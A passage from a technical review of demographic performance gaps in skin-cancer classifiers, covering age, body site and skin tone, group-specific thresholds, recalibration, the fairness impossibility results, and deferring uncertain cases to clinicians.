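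Infections such as shingles and ringworm were also more common at the new clinics than in the training data, and harmless moles were less common. When the team resampled the new cases to match the training data's mix of diseases, the model's accuracy rose to 84% on clinicians' photographs and 79% on patients' photographs. The dermatologists' accuracy changed by only about two points on the resampled cases, so the cases had not simply become easier.

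This is good evidence that an unfamiliar mix of diseases lowers a model's performance, but weak evidence that skin tone doesn't matter. Only 63 cases had skin types V–VI, and more than 500 had no recorded type. At an accuracy of about 73%, the margin of error for those 63 cases is roughly 11 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a large gap. The test also consisted mostly of rashes and infections, and the panel diagnosed cases from photographs and patient histories, without biopsies, so a model could do well on it and still miss many cancers.

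Rikhye and colleagues also found that rare conditions were more common among cases where the model's highest score was low. The model is therefore not always confident when it gets a rare condition wrong, and a low top score can sometimes serve as a warning.

PanDerm ranked lesions well in a 2026 test that included uncommon ones, but at its threshold it missed about three in ten malignant lesions. LaGrego reports a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, which together imply a sensitivity of about 70%.

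### Age

Age affects both how common cancer is and what harmless lesions look like. In the test images of the ISIC 2020 challenge, 67 of 5,306 lesions in patients under 50 were melanomas (1.3%), compared with 194 of 5,676 in older patients (3.4%). If a visual sign is five times as common in melanomas as in other lesions, a lesion with that sign has about a 6% chance of being melanoma in the younger group and 15% in the older group. A program that uses only the image gives lesions that look the same the same score, so it will overstate the risk in younger patients, understate it in older ones, or both.

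Harmless lesions also change as skin ages and accumulates sun damage. *Skin lesions of face and scalp* (Haenssle, Winkler and colleagues, 2021) tested Moleanalyzer pro, the risk-scoring program that NICE considered alongside DERM. The program correctly classified 16 of 18 moles as harmless, but only 17 of 30 sun spots and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are rough, harmless growths that become common with age. On 240 face and scalp lesions from Queensland, Australia, many of them on badly sun-damaged skin, its false positive rate was 52%, compared with 31% in the main test, and its AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.929. The study did not compare age groups, but older patients have more of these growths and more sun damage, so they would probably get more false alarms.

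Dominique and colleagues tested the three best entries to the 2020 challenge for age and sex gaps. They ran the models on 10,982 challenge images, 261 of them melanomas, and then, without retraining, on the 603 lesions of PROVE-AI. For each model they set a threshold that caught 95% of melanomas overall.

On the challenge images, the winning model, ADAE, ranked lesions about equally well in every group, with an AUROC of 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for older patients, and 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men. In PROVE-AI, ADAE's AUROC also differed little by age, at 0.853 for patients under 65 and 0.833 for those 65 and over. But its false positive rate was 46% in the younger group and 76% in the older one. It detected 30 of 32 melanomas in the younger group and 61 of 63 in the older one.

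Similar AUROCs with very different false positive rates suggest a threshold gap, in which older patients' scores are higher whether or not the lesion is cancer. Higher scores should also raise sensitivity in older patients. It was slightly higher, but with two missed melanomas in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

ADAE's calibration errors were linked to age on both PROVE-AI and the challenge images, though on PROVE-AI the test found about equal evidence of overstated and understated risk. Dominique and colleagues also examined two of ADAE's component networks, one that receives the patient's age and other details and one that receives only the image. On the challenge images, age was a strong marker of overstated risk for the image-only network but not for the other. This fits the idea that an image-only model cannot allow for how much rarer melanoma is in young people. On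 PROVE-AI, however, age was a strong marker for both networks, so supplying the patient's age does not reliably solve the problem.

The audit can't assess performance on darker skin, because the challenge images had no skin type labels and only 22 of the PROVE-AI lesions were on skin darker than type III. Its finding that skin type was not a strong marker of poor calibration therefore means little for darker skin. Even for light skin types, the paper is inconsistent. Its discussion describes ADAE as significantly worse at ranking lesions on type I skin than on type II, but its tables show slightly better ranking on type I and no significant difference.

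A larger study found a clearer difference in AUROC between the youngest and oldest patients. Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, tested ADAE on 653 melanomas and 918 other suspicious lesions from seven German university hospitals. The AUROC was 0.974 for patients under 35 and 0.879 for those over 74. The doctors who examined the patients in person also did worse with the oldest group, where their false positive rate was 30%, compared with 4% in the youngest. A test of ADAE's predictions across all age groups found no significant association with age (p = 0.104), so the evidence is strongest for the difference between the youngest and oldest patients.

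The age gap seems to come largely from the lesions themselves, so training on more images of older patients may not be enough to close it. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets with fixed proportions of each age group and sex from a pool of 35,884 dermoscopic images. Performance fell with age whether the training set had more younger patients, more older patients or a balance of the two. Sex gaps, by contrast, mostly followed the training mix. Lotfinia and colleagues also found age differences at a shared threshold in their 2026 classifiers.

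### Body site

Doctors look for different signs on palms, faces and nails, and a model trained mainly on images of the trunk and limbs has little chance to learn them. *Melanoma recognition by a deep learning convolutional neural network* (2020) tested Moleanalyzer pro on six sets of dermoscopic images, each with 30 melanomas and 100 benign lesions of a similar kind or from a similar part of the body. The program did well on the most common type of melanoma, on nodular (raised) melanomas and on melanomas of sun-damaged facial skin, with a sensitivity of at least 93% and an AUROC of about 0.93 or higher. Its results on the other three sets were mixed.

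The table lists these alongside the face and scalp results and those of Shah and colleagues, who trained a single network on public images and reported only the AUROC.

| Program | Site | Malignant / benign | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moleanalyzer pro | Palms and soles | 30 / 100 | 83% | 9% | 0.928 |
| Moleanalyzer pro | Nails | 30 / 100 | 53% | 32% | 0.621 |
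| Moleanalyzer pro | Mucosa (such as the lips and genitals) | 30 / 100 | 93% | 62% | 0.754 |
| Moleanalyzer pro, Haenssle and colleagues | Face and scalp | 52 / 48 | 96% | 31% | 0.929 |
| Shah and colleagues | Acral skin | 201 / 161 | not given | not given | 0.763 |
| Shah and colleagues | Head and neck | 199 / 128 | not given | not given | 0.838 |
| Shah and colleagues | Non-acral skin | 117 / 200 | not given | not given | 0.805 |

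Nails were by far the weakest site. Moleanalyzer pro missed 14 of the 30 nail melanomas, and its AUROC of 0.621 means that no threshold would have worked well. On mucosa it caught 28 of 30 melanomas, but only by also flagging most of the benign lesions. On palms and soles it ranked lesions as well as it did elsewhere, but its sensitivity was lower and it raised very few false alarms. This looks like a threshold gap, and a lower threshold might have caught more of the cancers.

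These figures are imprecise because each set had only 30 melanomas. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 66% to 93% on palms and soles and about 36% to 70% on nails. The weak result on nails is therefore fairly certain, but the shortfall on palms and soles may be due to chance.

ADAE did much worse on palms and soles in the German hospitals. Heinlein and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.649 there, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.798 for the dermatologists. On the head and neck, ADAE did better than the dermatologists (0.775 versus 0.660). The equivalent figure for Moleanalyzer pro on palms and soles is 0.87, but that is a different program tested on selected images, while every lesion in the German study had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to consider melanoma. The interval around ADAE's result on palms and soles is also wide (0.508 to 0.774), and a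 test for differences across all body sites was not significant.

Shah and colleagues found only a small drop in performance on acral skin and concluded that special image collections for such sites might be unnecessary. Their evidence for that conclusion is thin. To make up for the shortage of acral images, they showed the model the existing ones ten times as often, and the AUROC stayed about the same (0.756 against 0.763). But this only repeated the same ten melanomas, so the test can't show whether more varied images would help.

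Results were better when the training images included many acral melanomas. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Based Approach* describes a network that Yu and colleagues trained on 724 images of hands and feet, including 350 acral melanomas. It performed about as well as expert dermatologists and better than junior doctors. The network only had to tell melanomas from moles, but the result shows that a program can learn the signs of melanoma at these sites.

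Acral melanoma remains a concern for newer models. PanDerm's accuracy on exact diagnosis fell from 72.2% to 66.3% when it received clinical photographs and patient details as well as the dermoscopic image. Dermatology Times reports that Anriot and colleagues attributed part of this decline to a difference between the training images and the test photographs, and linked the cancers that both versions missed to under-representation of acral melanoma.

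Doctors find acral skin difficult too. Pham and colleagues cite a study in which 175 readers used a checklist designed for acral lesions on 144 melanomas and 533 moles. Its sensitivity was 92.5% and its false positive rate was 35%, no better than the readers' unaided judgement.

### Where site and skin tone overlap

Acral melanoma makes up a much larger share of melanomas in Black patients than in White patients, so a program that is worse at detecting it than other melanomas will miss a larger share of Black patients' melanomas, even if skin colour does not affect the program's accuracy.

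Differences in where melanomas occur could by themselves produce a gap in sensitivity of roughly nine points between White and Black patients. Moleanalyzer pro caught 93% of melanomas on ordinary skin, 83% on palms and soles and 53% under nails. In the US data, acral lentiginous melanoma makes up 2% of melanomas in White patients and 46% in Black patients. If a program had Moleanalyzer pro's sensitivities for every skin tone, and a third of acral lentiginous tumours were under a nail, it would catch about 93% of melanomas in White patients and 84% in Black patients.

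Dark-skinned people often have harmless pigmented bands in their nails, and Pham and colleagues advise doctors to take this into account when they examine a nail. A program that mistakes these bands for melanoma would give dark-skinned patients more false alarms. The Moleanalyzer test included benign nail pigmentation of this kind, and the program flagged 32% of the benign nail lesions.

Rarity overlaps with skin tone in the same way, since uncommon diseases made up most of DDI's dark-skin cancers but few of its light-skin ones. A rough correction gives the dark-skin group the same mix of common and uncommon cancers as the light-skin group, and assumes each model keeps its sensitivity for each type. ModelDerm's sensitivity on dark skin would then rise from 12% to about 22%, still far below its 41% on light skin. DeepDerm's would rise from 23% to about 30%, compared with 69% on light skin.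 By this estimate, the larger share of uncommon diseases explains about a third of ModelDerm's gap and much less of DeepDerm's. The correction relies on very few cancers and can't adjust for body site.

*Predictive Representativity* tested models trained on HAM10000 on 165 dermoscopic images from Bogotá, Colombia, labelled by skin type. The models had lower precision on darker skin, meaning that a larger share of the lesions they flagged were benign, but they were only slightly worse at detecting cancers. Precision depends on how common cancer is in each group as well as on the model, so a difference in precision doesn't show that the model treats the groups differently unless both have the same proportion of cancers.

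To separate the effect of skin tone from that of body site, a study would have to compare the same type of melanoma in the same place, such as melanomas on the soles of dark-skinned and light-skinned patients. This is feasible because acral melanoma is about equally common in Black and White Americans, so hospitals with mostly White patients also see cases. But melanomas on the trunk, arms and legs of dark-skinned patients are scarce, and without them researchers can't tell whether a program performs worse on dark skin in general or only on acral melanoma.

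The benign lesions need matching too, because both the AUROC and the false positive rate depend on them. For example, nail melanomas on dark skin should be compared with benign pigmented nail bands on dark skin, and the light-skin group needs benign nail lesions that are equally hard to tell from melanoma. If one group's benign lesions are easier, the program will appear to rank lesions better in that group.

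Performance also varies with lesion size. Heinlein and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.802 for lesions up to 6 mm across and 0.917 for larger ones. Doctors tend to find melanoma later in Black patients, whose tumours may therefore be larger and easier for a program to recognise. A comparison by skin tone that ignores size could make the gap look smaller than it is.

The study would also need to match age and the hospital or camera that produced the images. In the German data, ADAE's AUROC was 0.775 at one hospital and 0.921 at the others combined, a difference as large as many of the reported skin-tone gaps. Pham and colleagues also say researchers should define skin tone clearly, preferably by measuring it, instead of using race as a substitute.

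A matched study would help developers find the cause of a gap. Regulators would still need the unmatched figures, because a missed melanoma under the nail endangers the patient whether the program missed it because of the nail or the skin colour.

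## The case for moving the threshold

If a program misses too many cancers in one group of patients, the people running it can lower the score at which it flags that group's lesions. This is the easiest remedy, and they can use it without knowing whether the scores are low because of skin colour, body site or the clinic's camera. It therefore doesn't have to wait for a matched study, which could take years.

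In *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*, Stothers and colleagues (2025) chose a separate threshold for each skin type, a method they call "virtually cost free". It needs no access to the model's weights and almost no computing. Changing one group's threshold leaves everyone else's results the same, whereas retraining gives every patient new scores, which means testing the model again in every group. The model can still be retrained later. Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers and hospitals to examine each group's threshold before retraining.

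The case for moving the threshold is strongest for a hospital that licenses its skin-cancer program. The hospital can't fine-tune a model whose weights it doesn't have, but it may be able to change what its staff do with a score. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies a Canadian college in much the same position, which buys software to predict which students will drop out. The vendor chooses the inputs, the training data and the objective, and the contract gives the college no access to them. The college receives only the scores, but is still responsible for whether they are fair.

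### Choosing a threshold for one group

Suppose a clinic wants its program to catch 80% of the cancers on skin types V–VI. Staff first record each patient's skin type, which raises legal and practical difficulties. The clinic then collects a tuning set of lesions from that group, with biopsy results. The program must not have been trained on these lesions, because it would perform unrealistically well on them.

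The clinic sorts the malignant lesions in the tuning set by score and sets the threshold at the score that 80% of them meet or exceed. With 50 cancers, the threshold is the eleventh-lowest score, which leaves ten cancers below it. Lotfinia and colleagues found their shared threshold in essentially this way, and group-specific thresholds are found by repeating the step within each group. Benign lesions don't affect the choice of threshold, but they determine how many false alarms it causes.

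Next, the clinic freezes the threshold and tests it once on new patients. It can't reuse the tuning set for this test, because it chose the threshold to give 80% sensitivity on that set.

The new patients should come from the place where the program will be used. Dominique and colleagues compared ADAE's results on two collections at a sensitivity of about 95%. Its specificity was 71% on the ISIC 2020 challenge images but only 40% on the PROVE-AI lesions. The gap in false positive rates between age groups also differed. On the challenge images, the rate was about 31% in patients under 50 and 28% in older patients, so a developer setting thresholds by age would have found almost nothing to correct. In PROVE-AI, which divided patients at 65, the rate was 46% in the younger group and 76% in the older group.

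### What the extra cancers cost

The three invented groups illustrate the effect of setting thresholds by group. Each group has 1,000 lesions, 50 of them malignant. The shared threshold is 1.16, and the separate thresholds for groups B and C each give a sensitivity of 80%.

| Group and threshold | Cancers found (of 50) | False alarms | Lesions referred | Share of referrals that are cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
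| A, shared (1.16) | 40 | 117 | 157 | 25% |
| B, shared (1.16) | 26 | 24 | 50 | 52% |
| B, own (0.36) | 40 | 117 | 157 | 25% |
| C, shared (1.16) | 22 | 117 | 139 | 16% |
| C, own (0.16) | 40 | 415 | 455 | 9% |

In group B, the new threshold finds 14 more cancers and causes 93 more false alarms, or fewer than seven for each extra cancer. In group C, it finds 18 more cancers and causes 298 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra cancer.

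Sixteen false alarms per cancer may be acceptable. A dermatologist who biopsies any lesion with at least a 5% chance of melanoma accepts 19 false alarms per melanoma among lesions right at that cutoff. The total workload may also be manageable if the group is small. Suppose group C supplies 500 of a clinic's 10,000 lesions and the rest resemble group A. Lowering group C's threshold would raise referrals from about 1,560 to 1,720, or about 10%.

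The burden on group C's patients is much heavier. The program would refer 44% of their harmless lesions, compared with 12% in group A, and only one in eleven of group C's referrals would be cancer. Doctors who see mostly false alarms from one group may start to discount that group's referrals.

*MDSkin-Net* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many false alarms a lower threshold adds for each extra cancer caught, though only for all patients together. At its default threshold of 0.5, the program caught 52.1% of malignant lesions on a standard test set, with a specificity of 94.8%. At a lower threshold it caught about 70%, and about 55% of the lesions it flagged were malignant. Per 1,000 images, 195 of them malignant, the lower threshold catches roughly 35 more cancers and adds 70 more false alarms. The default was therefore missing cancers that the program could have caught with relatively few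 extra false alarms. Where cancer is rarer than in this test set, each extra cancer caught would come with more false alarms.

### Recalibration by group

A clinic can instead correct the scores and keep one cut-off. The usual technique, Platt scaling, converts a score s into a risk using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))). The clinic chooses a and b so that the predicted risks best match the biopsy results in the tuning set. Recalibration by group means choosing a separate a and b for each group.

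In the example, the right values are a = 2 and b = −4.9 for group A, and a = 2 and b = −3.3 for group B. The higher b cancels the downward shift in group B's scores. For group C, a is only 1, because a one-point rise in score is weaker evidence of cancer there. If doctors refer every lesion with a risk of at least 5%, they find 42 of the 50 cancers and raise 151 false alarms in each of groups A and B. In group C, they find 35 and raise 293 false alarms.

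Recalibration therefore brings group B level with group A but leaves group C behind, because it applies the same trade-off to everyone. Equalizing sensitivity means using different trade-offs across groups. At the thresholds that catch 80% of cancers, a borderline lesion has a 6.7% risk of being cancer in group A and a 3.6% risk in group C. Using those thresholds means accepting 14 false alarms to catch one more cancer in group A and 27 in group C. Both figures lie within the range that Marchetti and colleagues considered relevant for melanoma, so a clinic could defend either policy.

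Noise can also easily make recalibration look necessary. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, trained a network to recognise malignant lesions in 2,298 clinical photographs from Brazil, with about twenty times as many light-skinned cases as dark-skinned ones. The network ranked lesions about equally well in both groups, but several standard measures suggested worse calibration on dark skin. When the team cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, the difference disappeared.

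These measures of calibration error sort lesions into bins by predicted risk and average the absolute difference between predicted and observed frequency. On average, chance makes that difference larger, especially in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated program gives ten lesions a 20% risk, the observed share of cancers will typically differ from 20% by about ten percentage points. With 1,000 lesions, it will differ by about one. Ricci Lara and colleagues confirmed the effect on simulated data with known true risks and found that it matters most for models that are already well calibrated. A clinic that recalibrates its smallest group because the group's calibration error looks large may be fitting a and b to chance variation in the sample.

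### Equalised odds

The standard theory of group thresholds comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which distinguishes two goals. Equal opportunity, in this setting, means that sensitivity is the same in every group. Equalised odds also requires the false positive rate to be the same.

Both goals need only three facts about each tuning case: its score, its group and its true outcome. Hardt and colleagues showed that equal opportunity needs at most one fixed threshold per group. Equalised odds is harder to achieve, because each group's ROC curve limits the pairs of sensitivity and false positive rate that its thresholds can reach. Groups A and B have the same curve, so they can share a point on it. The curves of groups A and C meet only where the program flags everything or nothing, which makes it useless.

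The remaining option is to make the program worse for group A by adding randomness. At 80% sensitivity, group C's false positive rate is 44%. To match both numbers in group A, the program could flag every lesion that scores at least 1.57, then flag 40% of the others at random. It would still find 40 of group A's 50 cancers, but false alarms would rise from 117 to 415, with no benefit to group C.

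Hardt and colleagues regard this as an incentive. Under equalised odds, a program performs no better for anyone than it does for its worst-served group, so whoever relies on it has a reason to improve it for that group. This makes sense for lending, their main example, because the lender loses money on bad decisions. In a skin clinic, however, the patients in group A would have the unnecessary biopsies, and the vendor might not notice. Equal sensitivity is the more sensible goal for cancer.

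The same paper contains the best theoretical argument for adjusting thresholds after training. If the score is the best possible estimate of risk, a rule built from the score and the group alone can match the best rule that satisfies either goal, so developers lose nothing by training first and correcting afterwards. The further the score falls short of that estimate, the more they can lose. The argument is weaker for skin cancer because a model that has seen few cancers on dark skin is unlikely to be close to the best possible there, and moving the threshold cannot make up for what it failed to learn.

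Ignoring causes also has a drawback. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that produce identical combinations of score, group and outcome but have different causes, only one of which looks like unfair treatment. A clinic can't identify the cause from its tuning set either. If scores on dark skin are low because the clinic's camera underexposes it, a lower threshold will correct the problem only until the clinic replaces the camera.

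### When cancer is rarer in one group

Group thresholds also run into a mathematical conflict that more data cannot remove. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score can meet three reasonable conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the disease is equally common in both groups. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that malignant lesions have the same average score in both groups, and that benign lesions do too.

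The conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are malignant in A and 10 in B. Calibrated scores in a group must add up to its number of cancers. If malignant lesions have an average score of y and benign ones x in both groups, then 950x + 50y = 50 in group A and 990x + 10y = 10 in group B. The first equation gives x = 0.053(1 − y) and the second gives x = 0.010(1 − y). Both hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every cancer scores 1 and every benign lesion scores 0.

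Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a version that applies to flags instead of scores. She studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its scores were about equally well calibrated for Black and White defendants, yet it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often. She showed that if reoffending is more common in one group and flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend, the error rates must differ.

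If 5% of skin lesions are malignant in group A and 1% in group B, the same two groups as before, a separate threshold for B could give both groups 80% sensitivity and a 12% false positive rate. About 25% of the lesions flagged in group A would then be cancer, but only 6% of those flagged in group B. To bring that share to 25% in both groups, the clinic would have to raise group B's threshold until the program caught only 39% of group B's cancers.

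*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that two groups can have equal sensitivity and equally meaningful flags if their false positive rates differ. But in this example, group B's false positive rate would have to fall from 12% to 2.4% with sensitivity still at 80%. That would take an AUROC of about 0.98 instead of 0.92, so the program would need to rank lesions better in the group where cancer is rarer.

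This is not a reason to prefer retraining to moving thresholds, because Kleinberg and colleagues' proof covers every way of computing a score. The clinic has to decide what matters most. It can show doctors a calibrated risk for each patient and still use group cut-offs that equalise the error rates, provided the doctors know that a flagged patient in group B usually has a much lower risk.

Stanford's DDI dataset has almost the same proportion of malignant lesions in its light-skin and dark-skin groups, so tuning on it would hide any difference in how common malignancy is between those groups in practice. A threshold chosen on DDI for its sensitivity could still work elsewhere if the cancers look alike. But a recalibration fitted to DDI would be based on a malignancy rate of almost a quarter for lesions on dark skin, and would greatly overstate the risk in an ordinary clinic.

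### Evidence from neighbouring problems

No one seems to have published a test of separate thresholds by skin tone for detecting skin cancer. Stothers and colleagues suggest this is because dermatology researchers have mostly tried to fix gaps during training, since a lower threshold raises the false positive rate of the group it is meant to help and the mathematical results rule out a perfect solution.

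The DDI results allow a rough estimate of the false positive rates that would result from moving the threshold. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the invented groups, the AUROC determines the false positive rate at any given sensitivity. ModelDerm had similar AUROCs for common diseases on light and dark skin, 0.68 and 0.70. To catch 80% of those cancers, it would have to flag about 57% of benign lesions on light skin and 54% on dark skin. DeepDerm, with an AUROC of 0.55 on dark skin, would have to flag about 75%. Few clinics would want a program with so many false positives, even if its sensitivity were equal or nearly equal across skin tones. The false positive rates would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, where more of the lesions are easy to classify.

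Stothers and colleagues ran the closest experiment, on psoriasis, an inflammatory skin disease. Doctors use the area of affected skin to judge severity and choose treatment, and the team trained three networks to outline that area in photographs. Each network gives every pixel a probability of being diseased, and pixels above a threshold are counted as diseased. The team divided 754 images from 631 patients into training, tuning and test sets (30:30:40) and tried thresholds from 0.001 to 0.99 on the tuning set. They then fixed the best threshold for each skin type and ran the networks on the test set once.

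They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the program's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. For type VI skin, the group threshold raised U-Net's Dice score from 0.475 to 0.590, a gain of 24%. The other two networks gained 18% and 11%.

Only 16 of the 754 images showed type VI skin, so the team chose the type VI threshold on about five images and tested it on about six. The best thresholds for type VI were well below the others in all three networks, which is encouraging, but all three used the same few patients. Separate thresholds can also do harm when groups are this small. Dice fell for type IV by 5% with U-Net and 4% with another network, and for type V by 5% with one network and 2% with another. The best thresholds for these types were close to the overall one, so the separate tuning mostly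 fitted noise, even though it used roughly 29 images for type IV and 19 for type V.

Outlining a rash is also an easier problem than diagnosis. A threshold that is too high cuts off part of the rash, and one that is too low includes healthy skin, so each skin type has a best threshold in between. A cancer program has no best threshold until somebody decides how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer.

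A chest X-ray study by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, comes nearer to diagnosis. The team, which is not the one that reviewed dermoscopy, looked at rare findings in two large collections. They began with the threshold that maximised F1 for each finding, the rule the Stanford team kept for DDI. For the rare findings, they then switched to the threshold that gave the highest sensitivity in the worst-served group, as long as at least 5% of flagged images in the tuning data had the finding. They didn't change the model, so its ranking stayed the same.

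The miss rate for rare findings fell from 47% to 27% in VinDr-CXR, a collection from Vietnam, and from 87% to 74% in MIMIC-CXR, a much larger American collection. Flags for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays in VinDr-CXR and from 6.4 to 19.3 in MIMIC-CXR. In VinDr-CXR, a stricter floor of 10% limited the increase to 18.2 flags per 100 X-rays, but the miss rate was 31% instead of 27%.

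In the American data, the new rule also reduced miss rates more than changes to training did. Five training methods, two of which took account of patient groups, all left miss rates between 85% and 89%. The new thresholds lowered the same five models' miss rates to between 73% and 81%. Training mattered more in the Vietnamese data, where the best method cut the miss rate from 67% to 47% without any change to the thresholds, although that test set had only 56 positive cases of the rare findings. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues present their rule as a way to measure the problem, and it clearly does not solve the problem, since the miss rate is still 74%.

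Unlike group thresholds, their rule sets one threshold per finding for all patients, so the hospital needs to know people's groups only while tuning. But everyone gets the extra false alarms. In the invented example, a single threshold low enough to catch 80% of group C's cancers would find 48 of group A's 50 but also flag 44% of group A's harmless lesions.

### Fixing a system from the outside

McConvey and colleagues tested whether an institution can make a system it has bought fairer using only what the vendor lets it see. They couldn't run the experiment on the vendor's software, so they trained a substitute on about half of the college's 168,550 student records and treated it as a black box. They applied six published post-hoc methods to its scores and checked the results on 42,138 held-out records. A struggling student whom the system rates as likely to succeed is the counterpart of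 a missed cancer, because no adviser will get in touch.

Two methods made matters worse for international students because, as the team implemented them, they assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all in that group, and the share of struggling international students the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. A clinic that chooses which group to help by measuring sensitivity would avoid this mistake.

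Another method nearly eliminated the gap between men and women in how often the system correctly recognised students who went on to succeed. It did so by rating far more people as likely to succeed. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", since the measure on the institution's dashboard improves while the people it is supposed to protect do worse. A hospital that reported only equal specificity could make the same mistake.

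The method most like recalibration by group fitted a separate logistic regression to each group's scores. It changed 23 of the 42,138 predictions when the groups were age bands and none when they were based on gender or residency, probably because the team had already calibrated the scores. Another method set a threshold for each group so as to rate the same share of every group as likely to succeed. It flagged about half of all students, which at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would mean 100 cases per adviser. None of the six methods set group thresholds at a target sensitivity, so the study doesn't show that the clinic's procedure would fail, though it does show that the test has to include the workload. None of the methods worked well for the smallest group, the 42 test students whose gender the college had not recorded as male or female.

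Moving the threshold requires the program's scores, and some vendors may supply only a verdict, benign or suspicious. Hardt and colleagues showed that the only way to raise sensitivity in that case is to flag some of the cleared lesions at random. In group B, the shared threshold finds 26 of 50 cancers. To find 40 without the scores, the clinic would have to refer 59% of the cleared lesions, and false alarms would rise from 24 to 567 per 1,000 lesions. With the scores, it could find 40 cancers with 117 false alarms per 1,000. A hospital that wants to move the threshold therefore needs to secure access to the scores when it signs the contract.

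## The case for sending risky cases to a person

A lower threshold finds more cancers, but it can't separate a cancer from a harmless lesion with the same score. A doctor sometimes can, by feeling the lesion, comparing it with the patient's other moles, asking how it has changed and taking a biopsy. On this view, a skin-cancer program doesn't need to be right about every lesion if doctors examine the ones it is likely to get wrong.

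Suppose a clinic refers a share d of its lesions to a doctor, who gets a share e of them wrong, while the program gets a share r of the remaining lesions wrong. The clinic's overall error rate is (1 − d)r + de. Referring lesions lowers this rate only if the doctor makes fewer errors on them than the program would have. The clinic therefore needs a rule that picks out the program's mistakes and a doctor who can correct them. The same arithmetic applies if a separately trained model takes the doctor's place.

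### Handing over when confidence is low

Many rules for sending cases to a person rely on the program's own confidence. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a program answers when its confidence is above a cut-off and abstains otherwise.

For a classifier that gives a risk p of malignancy, a common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 when p is 50% and falls to 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%, so sending high-entropy lesions to a person means sending those with a risk near 50%. This can leave missed cancers unreviewed. A lesion with a 5% risk has an entropy of only 0.29, so it counts as a fairly certain benign case, although many dermatologists would consider a biopsy. A clinic can avoid this by sending the lesions with scores nearest its own threshold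 instead.

A single network's probabilities are often overconfident. Developers can reduce this problem with an ensemble, in which they train several copies of the network from different random starting points and average their outputs. If half the copies put a lesion's risk at 5% and half put it at 95%, the average is 50%, and the lesion goes to a doctor even though each copy produced a confident prediction.

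Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a list of possible diagnoses. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) applied it to a classifier built on Google's Derm Foundation model in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*. The method needs several hundred labelled lesions that were not used to build the classifier. For each one, the developers measure how far the classifier's output was from the true diagnosis. They then find the distance that 90% of the lesions fall within, with a small correction for sample size. For a new lesion, the list contains every diagnosis within that distance. A long list marks a difficult lesion, and a clinic could send a person any lesion whose list includes both benign and malignant diagnoses.

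If new patients resemble those in the labelled set, the list will include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. But that guarantee is an average over all patients, so if 5% of them have dark skin, it could be met even if the list included the true diagnosis for only 52% of dark-skinned patients and 92% of the others.

Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) ran the most direct test of handing over low-confidence skin-lesion cases, in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*. They trained classifiers on images from 18 sources in the ISIC Archive and tested them on 5,920 other images, about 30% of them malignant. An ensemble of networks got 7.4% of the test images wrong. When they set aside the 20% of images with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the error rate on the rest fell to 2.5%.

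These figures imply about 440 errors, of which about 320 were among the 1,184 images set aside. The rule caught nearly three-quarters of the errors, and the program was wrong on about 27% of the images it handed over. The handover would help only if a doctor were wrong less often than that, which the study can't show because no doctor read the images. The study's error rate also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

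Uncertainty seems to reflect how hard a lesion is to diagnose. Koole and colleagues compared five ways of measuring it, which ranked the images in broadly similar order. All five also gave higher average entropy to a separate set of 3,289 lesions whose recorded diagnosis was indeterminate.

Handing over only high-entropy cases fails when the program is confidently wrong. For each method, Koole and colleagues counted how many of the other four got an image wrong. Entropy rose with that count but fell again on the images that all four got wrong, where overconfidence was greatest. A clinic using this rule would therefore leave the program to judge the lesions it most consistently gets wrong, and adjusting the cut-off would not solve this.

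The team also noticed informally, without quantifying it, that nearly all the benign lesions with very low entropy had a measurement marker in the picture. The program may have learned that markers mean harmless lesions, although a clinician measures a lesion because it deserves attention.

The test can't show whether the rule finds mistakes on dark skin. The team included at least 100 test images of each Fitzpatrick type, but there were almost no malignant lesions on type VI skin and only three to six on each of types IV and V. Entropy was lower on darker skin, probably because nearly all of those lesions were benign. A clinic that applied the same entropy cut-off to everyone would send fewer dark-skinned patients to a doctor.

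### How low-confidence rules can widen a gap

Jones and colleagues tested handing over low-confidence cases on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays, none involving skin. They divided each dataset into groups and measured how accurate the program's remaining answers were as it abstained more often. Average accuracy rose in all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others and sometimes lost accuracy.

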